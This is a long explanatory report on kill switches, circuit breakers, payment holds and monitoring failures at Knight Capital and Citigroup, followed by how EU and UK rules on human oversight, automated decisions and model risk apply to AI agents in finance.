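According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the emergency stop in RTS 6 can be a mixture of switches and procedures, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them. To do this, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Its compliance staff must also always be able to reach someone with access to the emergency stop.

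A kill switch cancels orders but does not reverse trades. A firm that has bought $200 million of shares by mistake still owns them after using the switch, and may lose more if their price falls. The switch can also create a new risk. Some strategies buy shares and immediately sell futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) to protect against a fall in price. If the switch acts between the two steps, the firm is left with unprotected shares. RTS 6 therefore requires a plan for managing leftover positions, a way to shut down without disrupting the market, and a yearly test of these arrangements.

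### Five seconds in May 2010

A circuit breaker pauses trading automatically when prices or orders cross a set limit. The exchange runs it, so an individual trading firm cannot override it.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The manager's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth with each other. This raised trading volume without bringing in many lasting buyers, and the algorithm was designed to sell more when volume rose. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

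At 2:45:28 p.m., a circuit breaker at the futures exchange CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. IFM's *Flash Crash* (2011) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The pause was meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

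CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with allowing the orders that led to the rally. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund manager had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and its algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The recovery therefore did not depend on the big seller stopping, so it is more plausible that the pause helped by giving buyers time to return. But a single episode cannot show what would have happened without the pause, and the price may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers. The five-second pause was too short for most people to reconsider a decision, so many of the new orders probably came from programs.

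The pause covered only the futures. Many high-speed firms had systems that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far. These stops protected the firms, but they also took away orders that the market needed, as firms cut back or left the stock market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some well-known shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

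A month after the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual stocks. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to halt a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. A single trade at an absurd price could trigger that halt, so in 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* introduced to the public. The new mechanism sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. If trading cannot take place inside the band for 15 seconds, a five-minute pause begins.

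The new mechanism had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. It produced 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Those products averaged about three halts each, or at least 16 minutes without trading.

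Such a fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, other safeguards against a crash had kept nearly half of the shares the funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and fund prices fell much further than the value of the shares justified, which helped to set off another safeguard elsewhere in the market.

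On the morning of August 24th, 2015, trading paused in 302 of the 1,569 exchange-traded funds that were trading. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came from a surge in trading combined with a shortage of orders to trade against. They also found that a fund's size, usual trading volume and usual volatility did not predict whether it would pause, so an exchange could not have used these measures to identify the vulnerable funds.

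According to Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, 60% of the halts occurred while prices were rising from their lows, so they delayed the recovery. An analysis published by the SEC (2017) found that the gap between buying and selling prices for exchange-traded funds was seven times wider than usual that day, and wider still for funds with more halts. The halts may have widened the gap by making traders unsure when they could next sell, but disorderly trading would also have caused both the halts and the wider gap.

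Lifting the halts also added to the confusion because exchanges reopened stocks by different procedures, according to ICI, the fund industry's trade association. ICI wanted all exchanges to use one procedure, with orders going to the stock's main market. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) also concluded that inconsistent responses had made the day worse, although the halts were meant to stop panic from spreading.

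### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. It did so again on 7 January, when trading resumed for only a minute or two after the 15-minute pause and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator withdrew the breaker the next day.

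The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After a 5% fall, a further two-point drop would close the market until the next morning, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell at once. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The index triggered the first halt on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second threshold. This does not prove that wider spacing kept the American market open, because the two markets also have different investors and the two crises had different causes.

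Economists call the rush to trade before a limit takes effect the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. The breaker narrowed the daily price range but made prices more volatile within it. It also made the market more likely to reach the threshold.

The evidence from real trading is mixed. In a 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices accelerated as they neared the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. This suggests that traders rushed more to buy than to sell. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. The difference may be that traders rush when a limit could trap them for the rest of the day, but not when they expect to trade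 again within minutes. China's experience fits this explanation, but prices might have fallen just as fast in a panic without any breaker.

### Holding a payment

A bank can hold one suspicious payment without stopping the others. The time it has depends on the law.

An instant payment in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the sending bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept such payments since January 2025 and offer them since October 2025. The ten seconds include the checks at both banks and the messages between them.

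European lawmakers dealt with this partly by moving checks outside the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment. Before a customer authorises a payment, her bank must compare the name she entered with the name on the receiving account and warn her if they differ. Banks also check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of during each instant payment.

In Britain, a bank normally has until the end of the next business day to deliver an electronic payment, although most arrive much sooner. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer has been able to take until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day, tell the customer about the delay unless that would be unlawful, and cover any resulting interest or charges. It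 can hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police.

Suppose an order arrives at 10 a.m. on a Monday, and the bank's reviewers work from nine to five:

| | Latest time to deliver | Reviewers' working hours before then |
|---|---|---|
| Instant euro payment | 10 seconds past 10 a.m. on Monday | None in practice |
| Ordinary British payment | End of Tuesday | 15 |
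| British payment under suspicion | End of Friday | 39 |

A 20-minute review is 120 times as long as the whole euro deadline, so a bank that has doubts about an instant euro payment has to block or release it without one. In the earlier cost example, a payment with a 1% chance of being bad cost $32.48 to review, $49.50 to block and $100 to release. If the bank couldn't review the payment, it would block it, which costs about $17 more. An honest customer whose payment fails may bear most of that cost.

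The bank in the earlier example, whose staff could examine only 1,000 of its 5,090 daily alerts, would leave about 80% unexamined whether the limit was one day or four, because a longer hold does not add reviewers. The legal test also rules out holding every flagged payment, since a flag that is right less than 2% of the time is hardly a reasonable ground for suspicion on its own. British banks can therefore use the extra days only for a smaller group of cases with better evidence. When the hold ends, the bank still has to pay or refuse, so it needs to decide in advance what to do with unfinished cases.

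### When stopping does harm

The Bank of England and the FCA run a consortium on AI in finance, with members from banks, technology companies and universities. At its February 2026 meeting, some members asked whether using a kill switch to shut off one system could disrupt functions that others depend on, for example by delaying payments across the financial system (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

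The example was hypothetical, but the sums could be large. CHAPS settles an average of nearly £29 billion an hour over its 12-hour day. If a bank that sends a tenth of this stopped its payments for an hour, other banks would be waiting for almost £3 billion, and some might need that money to make their own payments.

An operator can reduce the harm from a stop by halting only part of its activity. RTS 6 requires trading firms to be able to withdraw any subset of their orders, and ESMA recommends gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market. A bank could likewise stop payments from one faulty program, or only those to new payees, while wages and payments between banks continue. This works only if the bank has built separate switches for these payments and can tell where the fault is. If corrupted data have spread through several systems, the bank may not know which payments are safe and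 may have to stop them all.

The operator also has to choose what happens to each process when it stops. For a trading algorithm, the safe state is usually to send no new orders while a person manages what it has already bought. A payment system can keep accepting instructions and hold them in a queue so that customers do not lose them. A benefits agency might keep paying existing claimants last month's amount while it suspends new demands for repayment. A mistaken benefit payment is usually easier to correct than a missed payment to someone who needs the money for rent. Some processes have no safe state, because delaying a payment can also do harm.

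Clearing the backlog after a stop can take longer than the stop itself. Suppose a system can process 200 payments a minute and receives 150. After an hour's stop, 9,000 payments are waiting. New payments keep arriving, so the system can clear only 50 of the waiting ones a minute and needs three hours to catch up. In the meantime, customers who think their payments have failed may send them again, and staff may try to enter urgent ones by hand, as Citigroup's did before the $81 trillion error. The bank therefore needs to check for duplicates, set an order of priority, and start with low caps in case the fault is still there.

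Staff can rehearse all of this. Members of the consortium suggested scenario analysis and wargaming, in which participants act out a crisis, to explore how AI systems might behave under stress. They also noted that AI agents may act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. In a rehearsal, a bank can measure how long its staff take to find the right switch, stop one part of the system and clear the queue. Banks that depend on one another also need to rehearse together at times, because a bank rehearsing alone cannot learn how the others would react to the missing payments.

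## How checks failed at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Regulators and courts have published accounts of a few failures in automated finance that are detailed enough to trace a warning from the system that raised it to the people who could have acted on it. The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million to a runaway trading program in 2012. Citigroup mistakenly sent almost $900 million to Revlon's creditors in 2020, sold $1.4 billion of shares in 2022, and credited a customer with $81 trillion in 2024. The same questions apply to all four failures: what the checks detected, who heard about it, what that person could stop, how long it took, and what it cost.

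### Knight Capital's missed server

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a trading scheme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part from the first day. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order against the firm, explains what went wrong.

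Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it from sending more orders once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if it ran. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

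Knight began copying the new code to the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to. The flag now started the new function on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth.

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. As SMARS processed early orders from some customers, another of Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, each referring to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

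The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by including the emails in its monitoring. That is plausible, but someone would also have had to understand them. Knight wanted Power Peg disabled, so a reader might have taken the message as good news. Only someone who remembered the function, which the firm had abandoned nine years earlier, would have had reason to worry that SMARS was trying to use it.

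After the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, involving over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's systems already held the information needed to stop this. One part of its order-handling software had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but did not pass that information to SMARS. No control compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. SMARS had a price limit, set at 9.5% from the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the opening for the day's first auction.

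At the opening, senior staff also noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the software could not match to a customer's order. Knight had given this account a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have taken effect almost immediately.

The staff were watching PMON, a risk tool that showed positions after the trades were made. It raised no alerts, did not display the limits and could not block orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. The account held trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit, but Knight had not connected anything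 similar to SMARS.

Knight's technology staff then spent most of an hour looking for the fault while the router kept trading. The firm had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. At one point the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, but here it left Power Peg on all eight servers, so more customer orders triggered it.

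Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. If it had disconnected the router after ten minutes, it might have lost roughly $100 million, depending on the prices at which it could sell the shares. Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

The Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control such risks, had been in force for a year. Knight's compliance staff had responded mainly by listing the firm's existing controls and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

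The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. One of the tools for building such an order was unavailable, so the trader typed it straight into the order management system. The system accepts either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth more than $7,600, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

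The trader did check the size. According to the FCA's penalty notice, one field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. That morning the price data were missing, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. Reading the full list would have meant scrolling through another 39 screens. The warning about the total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing data.

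Both regulators rightly criticised this design. However, the next screen was much simpler. It showed the number of orders left and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A better pop-up might therefore not have stopped someone who had just seen the number they expected.

Published accounts differ on how much of the basket got through because they count it at different stages:

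| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |

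The PRA emphasises the $196 billion that reached the electronic trading system. In announcing the fine, the FCA gives the $189 billion that went on to the algorithm. It also says Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion, which includes the seven rejected orders as well as the hard-blocked ones. The figures are consistent, and the FCA's notice contains both.

The hard blocks checked each order separately, rejecting any above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so they stopped more than half of the basket by value but let the rest through. The value limit would pass a basket of 349 orders just under $2 billion each, worth almost $700 billion in total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the London desk had none. Another hard block, which rejected orders larger than 95% of a stock's normal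 daily trading, would also have stopped the entire basket, but it covered only orders that bypassed the algorithm.

Within two weeks, Citigroup had extended both blocks to the London desk and cut the limit on a single order to $250 million. The new limits would stop a repeat of the same mistake but not every smaller one. The $4 billion basket limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader typed an extra zero and created a $580 million basket, the main protection would probably still be a soft block, which was set at $100 million at the time of the accident.

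### The alerts that nobody escalated

The orders reached the electronic trading system at 8:56:40. Within six seconds, it raised 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The alerts notified the monitoring team but did not hold the orders.

Because of planned leave, the team that normally monitored the alerts had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader's pop-up appeared. The team was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year. The covering desk usually handled orders from outside clients. Its staff could see on their screen that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader, but they did not escalate any of them.

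Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. Clients began to ask the covering desk why. The desk phoned Citigroup's trading desks and checked the newswires for an explanation, though alerts pointing to the cause were on its own monitoring screen. The desk learned from a senior manager that Citigroup had contributed to the fall, after the trader had cancelled the order.

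A second team monitored the firm's trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have received, so the team saw only eight. Such filters are meant to prevent alert fatigue, but this one hid the scale of the problem. Eight suspended orders might be a routine fault, but more than 200 from one trader would be hard to explain that way. The team escalated the alerts by email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the order had stopped trading. The email went to the desk that had already missed the 284 alerts. The team received no reply and followed up four hours later.

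The trader found the mistake by accident after opening a risk system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed one of $800 million, and growing fast, that would gain if they fell. The trader went back to the order, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30.

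Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute. The trader took three and a half minutes to stop the sale after noticing a problem. If the covering desk had phoned at 8:58 and the trader had then taken as long to stop the sale, sales at that average pace would have reached roughly $500 million, so a call could have prevented about two-thirds of the mistaken sales. A hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented all of them.

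Software was the main limit on the damage. The algorithm was built to spread its sales over the day to avoid moving prices, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled. Four automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders. One of them, which suspended an order if the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived, stopped only eight. Citigroup had raised that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody had reviewed it since. Both regulators concluded that the old threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

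The trade cost Citigroup $48 million. The FCA and the PRA then fined its London firm a combined £61.6 million, though the PRA's share also covered weaknesses going back to 2018.

### What Citigroup already knew

Several of these weaknesses had already appeared in an accident the PRA describes from May 2018, when a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk handling rejected orders, which also covered for the absent team four years later, saw the purchase but missed the matching sale, because its monitoring screen did not link the two or put the largest alerts first. The desk bought 2 million shares without setting a maximum price, which pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. In its own review, Citigroup recommended ranking alerts by size.

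In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that managers in the region were not monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks, including in the order management system behind the 2022 trade. They warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market. That November, a trader on the desk that later made the $444 billion error closed a pop-up warning about price limits and sent an order that failed to trade properly. The trader said such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. The loss was minor, but the episode suggests that people on the desk had become used to dismissing these warnings.

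In January 2021, Citigroup's staff switched off a check in its order router because another system already did the same job. A software bug also disabled the control that stopped duplicate orders. In May, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same stock. Citigroup's monitoring staff did not notice, because the disabled control was the one that would have alerted them. The exchange noticed the problem, and Citigroup stopped the router after it had sent more than a million orders.

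As at Knight, a change to one part of the software disabled a safeguard in another, and nobody found out until the router ran out of control. Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time, so each control could pass its test while orders moving between systems went unchecked. The PRA acknowledges that the firm fixed most of the problems its auditors had identified before the end of May 2022, but the London desk still lacked a hard block on the total value of a basket.

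### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That August, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a new one, and Revlon sent Citibank enough money to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how the bank tried to make these interest payments.

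The bank's loan software, Flexcube, made it awkward to pay the interest and rebuild the loan without the departing lenders. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Because Flexcube mostly handled payments to outsiders, it sent money out by default. Staff had to override that default and direct the principal, about $894 million, to an account inside the bank.

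Citibank required three people to approve the transaction, and all three did. One employee of a contractor in India entered it, a second checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware gave the final approval. On 11 August the bank sent the lenders the entire principal from its own funds, three years before the loan was due.

The bank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but managers acting for the others refused to return more than $500 million.

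Someone who receives money by mistake normally has to give it back. New York law makes an exception, called discharge for value, for some payments that settle a real debt. According to a report in the Lincoln Daily News, the managers argued that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed and that they had no reason to expect such a bad error from a sophisticated bank. They were in effect using the bank's reputation for careful checking as a reason to let the lenders keep the money. In February 2021, a federal judge in New York ruled in their favour.

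The Second Circuit overturned that decision in September 2022. It held that the exception did not apply, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent, and investors were trading shares of the loan at 20% to 30% of face value. Most of the managers had already authorised a lawsuit that described the company as insolvent, which was filed less than a day after the payment. The judges sent the case back to the lower court. By then, the error had kept Citigroup in a dispute over half a billion dollars for two years.

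American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that the bank needed to automate. The three approvals were also manual, and they probably failed together because each person checked the same transaction on the same misleading software. A fourth approver using that software might also have missed the mistake.

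An automatic check that compared the money leaving with the money received for the transaction could have been more useful. Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest, so the check would have shown a gap of almost $900 million. Knight lacked an equivalent check on orders entering and leaving its router. A simple limit on payment size would have been harder to use at Citibank, because a $900 million payment is sometimes correct at a bank that administers large loans.

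### The $81 trillion entry

In April 2024, prefilled zeros, another dangerous default, led Citigroup to credit a customer's account with $81 trillion. The two people assigned to the entry missed the error, as the Revlon approvers had. A third employee caught it while the bank could still reverse the entry, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025).

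According to Quartz, Citigroup reported the entry as a near miss to the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator. Two circumstances that did not depend on anyone's skill made the entry easier to catch and correct than the Revlon payment. The money was still on the bank's own books, so there was time to correct the entry. The amount was also absurd enough to distort the balances, whereas the Revlon payment matched a real debt.

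### The four cases compared

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup trade, 2022 | Revlon payment, 2020 | $81 trillion entry, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What showed the problem | 97 emails, then a growing position | 711 warnings, 284 alerts, then an unexpected position | Discovered by the bank after payment | Wrong balances |
| Who saw it in time | Staff who received the emails; senior staff at the opening | The trader and the covering desk | None of the three approvers | A third employee |
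| What they could stop | The router, but with no guidance on when | The trader could cancel; the desk could alert the trader | Nothing once the money had left | The entry, by having it reversed |
| Time taken | 45 minutes of trading | 14 minutes of selling | Discovered the next day | 90 minutes to notice, several hours to reverse |
| Cost | More than $460 million | $48 million, plus fines | More than $500 million in dispute for two years | No funds lost |

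The trader caught the 2022 error from a position with the wrong sign, and the third employee caught the 2024 error from balances that did not make sense. Both were looking at the results of an error, while the people who missed the errors had been looking at the instruction itself, on a screen that could mislead them. This suggests that a second reviewer is more useful when she works from different information, such as the account balance after a payment, than when she reads the same form as the first reviewer.

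Knight's senior staff noticed the growing position as soon as the market opened, sooner than anyone at Citigroup noticed the mistaken trade. Seeing it was not enough, because they could not tell where it came from and had no rule for disconnecting the router. An operator could decide in advance to stop trading if an unexplained position exceeds a certain size, and diagnose the cause afterwards.

All the monitors in these cases followed rules that people had written, such as an alert for any order above $25 million, and none had learned from data what normal activity looks like. The cases therefore show whether alerts led to action, but not how well machine learning detects errors. Better detection would have made little difference to the covering desk at Citigroup, which already had 284 correct alerts. A monitor trained on data might have combined them into a single urgent alert, but someone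 would still have had to read it and phone the trader.

Hindsight can also lead us to judge the people involved too harshly. The 284 alerts were right, but the FCA's notice does not include how many alerts about large orders the desk received on an ordinary day, or how many mattered. If most did not matter, the desk's failure to react was a predictable result of the system's design as well as a lapse by the people on duty.

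Published failures are a biased sample. The public knows about Knight and the 2022 trade because regulators imposed penalties, about Revlon because lenders went to court, and about the $81 trillion entry because someone showed internal documents to a newspaper. If the covering desk had phoned the trader within a minute, there might be no public record of the 2022 trade. These cases can show how checks fail, but not how often, or whether people fail more often than automatic limits. Three of the four also come from Citigroup. To estimate how often alerts lead to timely action, researchers would need a firm's complete log of alerts, including those that staff dealt with before any harm was done.

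## What regulators require and how AI agents strain it

The EU's AI Act requires certain AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Data-protection law in the EU and Britain gives people rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. Bank supervisors in the United States and Britain publish guidance on managing models. Most of these rules suit software that scores or decides one case at a time. They are harder to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions, such as payments, towards a goal.

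### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Whoever develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what an overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions
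- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The firm that uses the system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

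Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override a decision, but not that she approve it first, so a bank could comply with a person on the loop. The only exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee or how many errors she may miss. Being aware of automation bias may not help her much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent it.

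Technical standards could eventually fill some of these gaps. A developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

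### Which financial systems the duty covers

The list of high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes public benefits, personal credit, and life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission would interpret it:

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming essential public benefits | Yes |
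| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Scoring a company for a loan | No |
| Setting a loan's price, in a system separate from the credit assessment | No |
| Detecting forged documents in a loan application | No, if detecting fraud is the main purpose |
| Checking for money laundering | No, unless the system also assesses credit |
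| Placing trades or sending ordinary payments | Not on the list |

The fraud exception is fairly wide. Under the draft, a tool that looks for forged payslips stays exempt even if the lender uses its output when assessing credit. A false alarm could lead the lender to reject an honest applicant, but Article 14 would not apply to the tool.

The exception applies only to the entry on credit, not the one on benefits. So a European agency that used AI to reclaim benefits, as Michigan used MiDAS, would probably have to provide for human oversight. However, software as simple as MiDAS might not count as AI under the Act.

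The classification depends on what the system is for, so a lender cannot make its credit model exempt by adding a reviewer. Splitting the work would not exempt it either, because the draft treats linked components, including agents that act together, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. That would cover the earlier example of a loan application with five automated steps, even if a different agent carried out each one.

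None of this binds a bank yet. The EU postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a system already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs don't change.

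### Rights against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers decisions a machine makes alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. According to the law firm DLA Piper, European data-protection authorities have consistently said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

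Britain inherited the same article, which generally prohibited such decisions with narrow exceptions, but has since replaced it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new version generally allows them if the firm provides safeguards. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The new version took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

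Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report on automated decisions in the British public sector, points out that adding a human reviewer can therefore exempt a decision from the rules on solely automated decisions. This gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, so the rules' effect depends heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted.

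The Act does not define it further, though ministers can do so through regulations. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, calls for active review before a decision takes effect, not a token sign-off, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*.

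Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing 1,000 applications a month. An employee who spends five seconds confirming each refusal needs 83 minutes a month, and the decisions would almost certainly still count as solely automated. If she spends 20 minutes reading each file and can reverse the refusal, the decisions probably would not count as solely automated, but the work takes 333 hours a month. Many lenders will want a level of review between these two, and nobody has said how much is enough to keep a decision from counting as solely automated.

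A British lender can also leave out the reviewer and rely on applicants to object. This costs less, but Michigan's experience shows that people may not appeal even when a finding is wrong.

### Guidance on model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, outlines the new guidance, which describes good practice in testing and validating models, monitoring their results and assigning responsibility for them. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

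The definition of "model" excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. It would therefore cover a classifier that scores payments for fraud, but not a rule that flags every payment above $25 million or an agent that reads the score and decides what to do.

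The guidance is also not enforceable, and the OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. It therefore does not require banks to keep a person involved, even for the models it covers. Banks must still follow other rules, including the limits on trading systems. When the regulators issued the guidance, they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

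The supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out principles for managing model risk at British banks. In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium said that firms often class generative AI as high-risk under these principles. That can make it hard to match the controls to the actual risk. An assistant that drafts internal emails, for example, might get much the same controls as one that prepares loan decisions. The members suggested managing risk across the whole system, including the instructions given to a model and the documents it retrieves, because each part can change separately.

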